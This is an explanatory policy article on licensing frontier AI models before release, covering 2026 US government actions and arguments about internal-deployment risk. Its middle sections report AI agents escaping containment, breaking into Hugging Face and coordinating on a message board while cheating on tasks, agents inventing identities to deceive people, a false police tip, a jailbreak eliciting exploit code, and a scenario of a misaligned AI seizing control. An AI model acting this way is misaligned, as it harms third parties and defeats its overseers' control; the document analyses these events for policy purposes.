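# Why some AI safety researchers oppose licensing frontier models before release, and how review trades against release speed

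## What a pre-release licence is, and what the United States did in 2026

A pre-release licence for artificial intelligence, sometimes called pre-approval or approval regulation, is a rule that forbids a developer to release a model until a public authority approves it. It is usually compared to the rule for medicines, which a company may not sell in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved them. The licence would apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best in existence, or more so. Since 2023, some people who fear that such models could help build weapons, cripple infrastructure or escape human control have called for licensing. Others with the same fears oppose it, mainly because they think the greater danger comes from what companies do with their models before release.

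Public release makes a model available to customers or the general public, either through a service that the developer runs or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Limited release gives access to a chosen group of outside users, before public release or instead of it. Internal deployment comes before either, when the developer's own staff use the model, often for research on the next one. The best model inside a company is therefore usually more capable than the best one the public can use, a difference called the internal-public gap.

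Any law on the subject also has to define which models it applies to, known as covered models. A common way to do this is with a compute threshold, a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. The authority then needs evidence about each covered model, and most of it comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models.

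### Five regimes, one model

Larch is a hypothetical model whose developer finishes training it on March 1 and wants to start selling it to the public on May 1. In the company's own evaluations, Larch finds and exploits software flaws better than any model on the market. The table lists the regimes from mildest to strictest.

| Regime | What the developer must do before May 1 | If the authority is silent on May 1 | If the authority judges Larch too dangerous |
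|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duties | Publish a safety plan and the results of the cyber evaluations | Larch goes on sale | It can object in public and punish false or missing reports |
| Notice to government | Tell the authority in confidence what Larch can do and when the sale begins | Larch goes on sale | It can warn the developer and help likely targets to prepare |
| Mandatory evaluation without a veto | Give government or outside testers access for a fixed period | Larch goes on sale once the period has run out | It can hand over or publish its findings, and the developer decides |
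| Power to block | Meet whatever reporting or testing duties the law adds, but ask no permission | Larch goes on sale | It can order the developer to hold Larch back, or to withdraw it later |
| Licence for every release | Apply, with evidence that Larch meets the safety standards | Larch stays off the market | It refuses the application |

Publication duties and notice to government are transparency requirements. The developer must publish or report safety plans, evaluation results or incidents, but needs nobody's permission to release. A power to block is legal authority to stop or reverse a release, whether or not every release needs approval first. It differs from a licence mainly when officials do nothing. If the agency is short of staff or cannot decide, Larch can be released under a power to block but not under a licence. Officials also bear the burden of proof if they want to block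 Larch, whereas under a licence the developer must show that it should be released.

Legislators can combine these regimes, for instance by requiring publication from every frontier developer and allowing the government to block a release only in an emergency. But even a strict rule about release does not cover what the company's staff do with Larch between March 1 and May 1. Regulating that internal use requires separate provisions.

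### Licensing release and licensing development

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a much-discussed early proposal by 24 researchers and lawyers, set out three ways to make developers comply with safety standards. The lightest is voluntary self-regulation and certification, which the group thought insufficient for frontier models. The second is a supervisory authority that can demand information, name offenders publicly, fine them and, in bad cases, bar them from the market. Because such an authority penalises breaches after they happen, the group also considered a preventive approach, which is to require a government licence.

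A licence can cover either releasing a model or developing one. A deployment licence requires the developer to show that a finished model meets specified safety standards before offering it widely, much as a drug company must complete its trials before selling a drug. A development licence covers building the model, and could require the company to secure its models against theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks of a training run before starting it. Approval at this stage is less common in other industries, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

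Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a licence for development might be "a useful complement" to one for deployment, and they gave several reasons. Thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before the developer sells anything. Companies use models internally and try them on small groups of outsiders before a wider release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on general sale, because the developer uses them to produce intellectual property and sells that instead. Some safety researchers now make similar observations, but use them to argue against a release licence.

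They attached conditions to both kinds. They thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They warned that premature rules could lock in poor standards, hamper safety research as well as other work, and strengthen incumbents. They also said evaluation methods were at an early stage. The paper carries a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it, so it is weak evidence of what any one of the 24 believed.

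Others asked for licensing that year with fewer reservations. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, said, "I think we need a licensing regime." He wanted the government to be able to forbid the free sharing of models above a certain size and capability, and to require security guarantees before deployment. Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, sent congressional leaders a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. It asked for a tiered federal regime with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A new agency would refuse authorisation unless the developer could show that a system was "ethical,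 fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. This test is much wider than one for catastrophic danger, and the letter also applied it to high-risk uses of narrower systems.

### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The United States had no such licence when 2026 began. In April, the developer Anthropic chose to release Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, only to select partners, The Information reported. That decision led to the events that followed.

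In early May journalists learned that the White House was considering an executive order requiring government testing and approval of AI models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said on television that future models which might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released to the public only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out* collected the reactions, most of them hostile. In the same week CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to evaluate their models before deployment. The agreements gave CAISI no power to block a release.

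The order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2 was milder than Hassett's description. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, in consultation with other offices, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The benchmark would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in progress met the designation, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would have early access.

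The government's access would last up to 30 days; an earlier draft had allowed 90. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the 30 days run before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, not before public release, so the government would see the model earlier than under a review tied to the public launch. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so danger in another area, such as biology, would not make a model a covered frontier model.

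Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Tech Policy Press, the May draft had contained the same disclaimer, even though officials had been comparing the plan to an "FDA for AI". The president probably could not have required permits anyway, according to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, because a compulsory permit would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Formally, then, the order created a voluntary evaluation with no power to block a release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless argues that the order laid the foundation for a stricter system, because a mandatory regime would need the same kind of government benchmark for dangerous capability.

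### The June interventions

Ten days after the signing, a government order led Anthropic to take a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, reported that the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

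The reason came out over the following weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models already on the market could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. This account comes from Anthropic, the company under restriction. The government has not published its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' reasons.

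Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, after almost three weeks offline. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop, although the June 2 order had not given anyone the power to grant approval.

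The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this cooperation began before the action against Anthropic. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. Two days later, OpenAI began a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the about 20 companies that took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the restriction as a short-term step taken at the government's request. It objected to this kind of access process as a "long-term default" because such a process keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

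Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that a source had confirmed clearance for a broad launch on July 7. OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. That was 13 days after the preview began, on top of the month of private previews.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on August 1. The White House finished it on time, went through it with selected companies on August 4 and kept it secret, so what outsiders know of it comes mostly from people whom officials briefed. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models. Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge, and they encouraged companies to submit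 models as close as possible to their public form. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to hold the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. That limit applies to internal deployment, which an ordinary release licence would not cover.

Several groups have tried to get the text of the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit, filed on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, for the framework and its legal basis. Later that month more than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked the White House to publish it, in a letter that Semafor obtained. On October 30 the government answered the lawsuit by withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, and it was still withholding them in early November. Bot Mutiny's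 *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) listed some of the titles from the government's index, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31.

Some policy writers conclude that the United States now effectively requires a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation of what its writer had argued since the order was signed, that it set up compulsory pre-approval, and adds that "nobody knows" the requirements. From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees. It argues that no single step makes a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one, because the action against Anthropic threatens every later developer. In October, Adam Conner, who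 wrote that article, was still listing open questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including which models the framework covers.

GPT-5.6 came closer to being licensed than Fable 5 did. The government used export-control law to block Fable 5 after its release. GPT-5.6 was finished and waited for official consent before release, but that process rested on a request that OpenAI accepted. A full licence would be legally required for every covered release and would specify what applicants had to show. On the public record, the 2026 arrangement does neither, and it excludes open models. For a leading developer of closed models, the practical difference from a full licence may be small.

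### Who opposes licensing and who supports it

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the clearest safety-based objection to the May proposal. She told Politico that many of the most concerning risks come from internal use, and that barriers to release would lengthen the time companies hold advanced models nobody else can examine. She opposed a veto but not government involvement, and suggested giving agencies early access in an advisory role. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), made the more limited point that developers must keep monitoring a model after its release, which a supporter of licensing could accept. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also criticised pre-approval, but they are free-market critics of regulation, so their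 opposition is weak evidence of what safety researchers think.

On the other side, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice declared "firm support" for licensing in 2023, and Matheny endorsed it just as directly. Anderljung and colleagues supported it conditionally, for the highest-risk activities. Anthropic wants a power to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statutory process, which is less than a licence, and it maintained that position in its statement protesting the June 12 directive. OpenAI's position is less clear. It objected to the improvised procedure for the GPT-5.6 preview, but that objection does not show that Altman has abandoned his 2023 suggestion.

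These are the positions of particular people and organisations, and they do not show how common each view is in the field. Agreement on testing is much broader. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98 percent agreed that the leading laboratories should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. An expert can agree with that and still oppose requiring government approval before release.

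## The argument that the danger comes before release and that delay adds to it

Toner's objection to the May proposal contains most of an argument that other safety researchers have made at greater length. It has four premises:

1. Much of the catastrophic risk from frontier models arises while a company trains them and uses them internally.
2. A licence for release leaves that risk untouched.
3. Waiting for approval lengthens the time during which only the company uses the model.
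4. This private period does harm, because the public and outside researchers learn late what the model can do, power concentrates in the company, and AI may build its successor unseen.

If the danger arises before release and a release licence cannot address it, the licence is insufficient. That alone is no reason to oppose one, since legislators could require a licence and also add rules for the earlier stages. The argument that a licence would make things worse depends on the claims about delay, which have less evidence behind them.

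### Risks inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an early statement of this argument, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, in January 2025. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense, METR argues, because the risk falls on customers, who face it only after the sale. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, and employees could misuse it for ideological reasons or for gain. A model working as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, could also pursue goals that nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy itself off the company's computers or persuade people to help it.

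A company can end the risks from public access and internal use by withdrawing access to a model and no longer using it, but the model can still be stolen for as long as the company stores it. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to secure their existing models before building stronger ones.

The version that staff use may also be more dangerous than the version on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the two usually differ. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal model, unlike a customer's chatbot, may also be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs on the company's servers. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions.

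None of this shows how much of the total risk comes before release. METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure", though an insufficient one, and took no position on licences. Its post supports the view that danger begins before release, but it is weak evidence that METR would oppose a licence.

### The containment failures of summer 2026

When METR wrote, misbehaving agents inside a company were mostly a prediction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running several models, with reduced safeguards, on 898 difficult tasks in exploiting software. It meant to keep them off the internet, but agents that were stuck found ways online, exchanged messages through an internal software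 service and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an outside investigation, which found that some 1,200 agents shared the message board and about 700 joined the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. They had the affected service rebuilt, testing resumed, and the agents escaped again.

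The agents seem to have been trying to get a high score. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue", telling Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had an assignment and cheated at it. OpenAI also lists cheating as a main cause, along with the agents' persistence at impossible tasks and their habit of adopting one another's goals. The episode is good evidence that an unreleased model can do unauthorised harm to outsiders, but it was not an attempt to seize power, and the harm was nowhere near catastrophic.

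Other failures came to light over the following weeks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major ones by early September, including the Hugging Face break-in. In the other two, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks, and agents under evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute invented human identities to deceive people. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, also reports that the research lab Transluce found attempts to hack a Canadian government site, though it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, and that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

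| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 10–13, with warning signs from late May | Hugging Face reported a breach on July 16; OpenAI admitted its part on July 21 |
| Takeover of the German-language wiki | Under way by May 26 | Early September |
| Attempts on Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Late September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | October 9 |

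Outsiders learned of these events between several days and four months later, which supports the claim that they learn late. The events are less clearly linked to unreleased models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, was already on the market. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale on July 9, also copied part of the Hugging Face attack inside OpenAI's tests. In the British case, a government evaluator was running the agents, so a law that requires more official testing would also create more places where a test can go wrong. The common factor seems to be agents working on hard or open-ended tasks with too little containment.

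The best outside judgement of the catastrophic risk is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The premise that much of the catastrophic risk arises internally is therefore mainly a forecast about models later than those of mid-2026.

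### What a release licence can reach

The timing of the OpenAI case illustrates the opponents' point about licensing well. While officials were still reviewing GPT-5.6, agents running on the research model were getting onto the internet and gaining administrator access to an internal service. Even a strict licence for GPT-5.6 would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

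Kwon and Casper looked for the same gap in four legal texts as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The federal bill is the closest to a licence. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and forbid them to deploy a system that did not comply. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept its system to itself could ignore a request without triggering the ban. Officials would also have to know that a system existed before they could ask about it, and they would have few signs of a purely internal one.

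The state laws go further. Both require large developers to explain how they assess risks from internal use and to send the authorities confidential summaries every quarter. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that calls for an assessment or provides a way to check the summaries. The EU Act probably covers a model that a company puts into service for its own use, but the detailed report on the model's capabilities is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal models change constantly. Staff may retrain a model and connect it to new tools every day for a month without any single change being material under the company's own criteria.

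Legislators could close some of these drafting gaps. Many statutes use "deploy" loosely enough that a regulator could read it to include internal use. Anderljung and colleagues' development licence would cover the earlier stages directly. Even a release licence could influence those stages somewhat, because companies want to sell their models. One penalty that Kwon and Casper list is a bar on external deployment until the company shows that its internal use complies with the rules. An authority could also ask every applicant how it secured the model, what staff used it for and what went wrong, and refuse those with bad answers.

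Kwon and Casper note that the FDA receives detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, so drug companies deal with the regulator long before they sell anything. A licence for frontier models that worked the same way would be much broader than the proposal Hassett described on television, and the premise that licensing leaves internal risk untouched would not hold for it.

Licence conditions about earlier conduct still have limits. By the time a company applies, the internal use has already happened, so the threat of refusal mainly affects how the company handles its next model. The threat has no effect on a company that makes its money by using the model internally. Tying duties to launch may also lead staff to rush them and encourage everyone to regard an unreleased model as safe. The premise holds for a licence that covers only release, but a licence with conditions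 about earlier conduct would reduce some, though not all, internal risks.

### How delay widens the internal-public gap

Approval lengthens the period before release only when the developer has finished everything else and is still waiting for it. If officials examine a model while the company is still testing it and building safeguards, the review need not delay the launch.

When the date does move, the amount of progress held back depends on how fast the company is improving its models. If progress runs at *r* times its earlier pace, a delay of *d* days holds back *r* × *d* days of progress at that earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put *r* at about 2 for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks. At that rate, a 30-day review would hold back about 60 days of progress at the earlier pace. To hold back only 30, officials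 would have to finish in about 15 days.

The delay a review adds depends on when it starts. Larch, the hypothetical model, finishes training on March 1 and is due to launch on May 1, which gives its developer 61 days to work on something better before launch. If progress is twice as fast as before (*r* = 2), that equals 122 days of progress at the old pace, a rough measure of how far ahead the company has moved. A 30-day review that begins on May 1 raises the figure to 182 days, but one that begins on April 1 adds nothing because it ends by the planned launch. The gap also grows when progress speeds up and the calendar delay stays the same, so it can widen even without a licence.

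The factor of 2 is uncertain. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have free access to Anthropic's systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. A 30-day review would therefore span as much progress as 33 to 87 days at the earlier pace, or 42 days using the wider set of models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic is also only one company, although in April Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong signs of acceleration across the field on three of the four measures it examined.

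Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to improve software for AI capability to advance twice as fast. Cotra's colleagues at METR made the assessment, but Cotra did not work on it or see the unredacted version. Capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra speed. Software must then improve three times as fast if it had supplied half of earlier progress, or two and a half times as fast if it had supplied two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

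Improving software takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses that the total increase in labour is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic staff have informally reported. On that guess, a company's researchers would do about 300 days' worth of their former work during a 30-day review but make only about 60 days' worth of progress.

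Government review accounted for a small part of the time that models were kept private in 2026. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24 and, by its own choice, had not released it to the public four months later. A mandatory 30-day review could add to such delays or overlap with them. The unpublished August framework would also have developers limit their employees' access to a model during the review. If developers complied, they would have less private use of the model while everyone else waited, and the usual argument that delay adds to the danger would be much weaker.

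### The two-step account of takeover

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes the most developed argument that a wide gap matters because of what happens inside it. The post appeared around late June 2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The writer worries about a takeover by an AI whose goals no human shares, or by one that serves a single person or small group, and describes both kinds of takeover as a two-step cycle.

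In the first step, a company deploys an AI internally, where employees can use it and it can do AI research on its own. The company uses it to develop a more capable AI, which it releases in the second step. If the new AI wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research, and the cycle repeats.

The writer thinks guarding the release would be too late, even though the catastrophe happens in the second step. The AI that does the research shapes its successor's goals, so a misaligned AI with full control of research is already in a very strong position. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

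The writer considers it very unlikely in practice, though possible in theory, that an authority could refuse to release such an AI until it was safe. An AI capable of takeover might appear safe in every test, or outmanoeuvre its opponents in the political fight over its release. Competition at home or abroad would also push towards release, because the AI would be extremely useful. Even if the authority still withheld it, the AI might escape, or someone might steal it and run it elsewhere.

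On this account, delaying release also does harm. Society has less time to understand each advance and respond to it. A few people have the strongest AI to themselves. Outside safety researchers can't study or use the best models, and everyone else lacks tools that might help them reason and coordinate. The writer concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

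The conclusion is tentative. The writer calls the post less polished than usual, warns that they could easily change their mind, and is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do net harm. The argument also casts doubt on more policies than many opponents of licensing would like. These include the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which all attach duties to release, and proposals to make developers liable for harm. Anyone who uses the argument against licensing also has to consider whether a transparency law they favour would delay releases.

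By November there was some evidence that the first step had begun. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it, and Anthropic said the same in an amended securities filing of November 10, based on expected progress. This evidence does not show that the models doing the work are misaligned.

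The account is weaker where it links delayed release to a worse outcome. A company will use its best model for research whether or not customers have it, so delaying release does not put AI in charge of building its successor. At most, a delay leaves outsiders less informed while that happens and less equipped to respond. Even release may not inform them much. Outsiders would have learned nothing about OpenAI's research model from quicker approval of GPT-5.6. The public knows about the Hugging Face break-in from company disclosures and an outside investigation, and about the speed of research at Anthropic from METR's visit, after which Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Customers cannot learn such facts by using a product, though they can learn what a released model is able to do, and a delay does keep them from learning that.

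The claim about power is simpler, though it rests more on reasoning than on observation. A company with sole access to the best AI can use it to find flaws in other people's software, to trade or to lobby, and delaying release prolongs that advantage. Release gives competitors and critics a comparable tool, but not the company's next model, its helpful-only versions or its computing power.

In a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the delay in nearly the opposite place. He finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He judges the choice by its effects on people's own lives, including what they lose by waiting, and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A brief pause at the end is attractive if people can use it to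 make the finished system safer. On the two-step account, however, the pause would come after the system's goals had taken shape.

### Misuse, rivals and selected outsiders

The argument is weakest on misuse by outsiders. Apart from thieves and dishonest employees, people cannot use a model to commit crimes until its developer gives them access. METR acknowledged in 2025 that testing before release can prevent many such harms, including cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Licensing that kept a dangerous model off the market would do the same.

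*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that holding back the first models with a real potential for catastrophic misuse probably lowers the risk for some weeks or months. It considers the effect less clear over one to five years, because gradual release teaches people what the models can do and lets more defenders use them. Beyond that, it expects the main danger to come from technologies that future superintelligences invent, and argues that delay would probably leave society less ready for them. The trade-off also differs by field. Defence against biological attack is probably harder than defence against cyberattack, but a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biological requests without depriving many defenders of help.

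A more deliberate strategy would keep the public permanently some distance behind, so that defenders always had better tools. The writer takes this seriously but thinks it would be expensive and require great discipline. If the restraint broke down, the public would get several advances at once, with little preparation.

Release also helps rivals, which the writer calls plausibly its biggest downside. Competitors can use a new model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers (distillation). Both bring powerful AI closer and shrink the lead that might give a cautious developer time to slow down. METR's figures strengthen both this objection and the argument about the gap, because the more a model speeds up research, the more it helps the company that keeps it private to pull ahead, and the more competitors gain if it is released. Developers can try to block requests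 that concern frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. The writer guesses that the benefits of release outweigh the help it gives rivals.

Giving selected outsiders early access might avoid some of the drawbacks of both release and delay. Toner favours a version of this, and told Politico that it "obviously would have been better" for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American infrastructure from attack, to have had Mythos early and used it to coordinate defences. Safety researchers could also be given early access to study an unreleased model. The AI Futures Project post says that limited access brings some of the benefits but probably misses most of them, because a small group will not discover everything a model can do and the wider public will remain unaware.

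How much is lost depends on the harm. A few well-chosen laboratories could examine a model for signs of deception, and an agency could warn hospitals and power companies about new kinds of attack. Limited access does little to reduce the concentration of power, and may increase it if the company chooses who gets access. Small defenders would also lack access. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded to the break-in by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company makes money from openly shared models, but it was also the victim of the attack.

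### Delaying release as a first step

Some supporters of slower AI development might accept every premise of this argument and still favour delaying releases, because governments and companies that are used to delaying releases may find it easier to delay internal use, and then training. The AI Futures Project writer finds this "very possible" and asks those who hold the view to admit it, at least to themselves.

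Events since June give the idea limited support. The government's interventions in June were mainly about release. The August framework's limits on employees modestly extend government intervention to internal deployment, but they depend on voluntary cooperation.

Launch review does not seem to have caused the recent restraint in training. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, after the summer's incidents. In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI says it delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Both companies said they slowed down because of safety problems, which had not come to light through a launch review. In future, if officials and the public came to think of launch approval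 as the safety measure, they might feel less need for one that applied earlier.

Rules that keep a new model out of research for a time would directly address the period of internal use before release. The AI Futures Project writer goes further and would prefer companies to publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them in that research.

### Small disasters as warnings

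The AI Futures Project post argues that people will learn from ordinary use of capable models, which requires no one to get hurt. This argument is sometimes confused with a claim the post does not make, that early release is good because it would lead to smaller disasters sooner, and these would frighten the public and governments into acting before a larger one.

The claim is uncertain as a prediction. A frightening event can lead to useful laws, hasty ones, or a few weeks of attention. One piece of evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot". OpenAI tightened its safeguards and slowed some training. On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where Chris Painter testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Nobody had died, and most of the harm came from a model that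 was never on sale. So a serious warning can come from an internal failure, if the company or its victims disclose it.

The moral objection would be serious even if the prediction were right. People would die in a preventable attack for the sake of a political lesson, without having agreed to it, and whoever released the model expecting such an attack would bear some responsibility for their deaths. It is also hard to see how anyone could keep the disaster small. A pathogen made with a model's help might kill far more people than the lesson required. Before accepting such a risk, one would have to show that the lesson could not be taught another way. Prompt reporting of internal failures, including near misses, is an obvious alternative that does not depend on releasing a dangerous model.

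## Which models would need a licence

Legislators and policy writers have used three main criteria to decide which models to cover: the computation used in training, what a model can do in tests, and the size of its developer. The laws now in force impose safety and reporting duties when their thresholds are met, but do not require a licence. Anyone drafting a licensing law would probably start with the same thresholds.

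### Five thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it defines as those with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training computation as a proxy because capability is hard to define in law. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. Safeguards do not count as such evidence, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact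 equivalent.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 FLOP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often use a high figure like this, following Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. SB 53's fuller duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on a classified cyber benchmark rather than a compute threshold.

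The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

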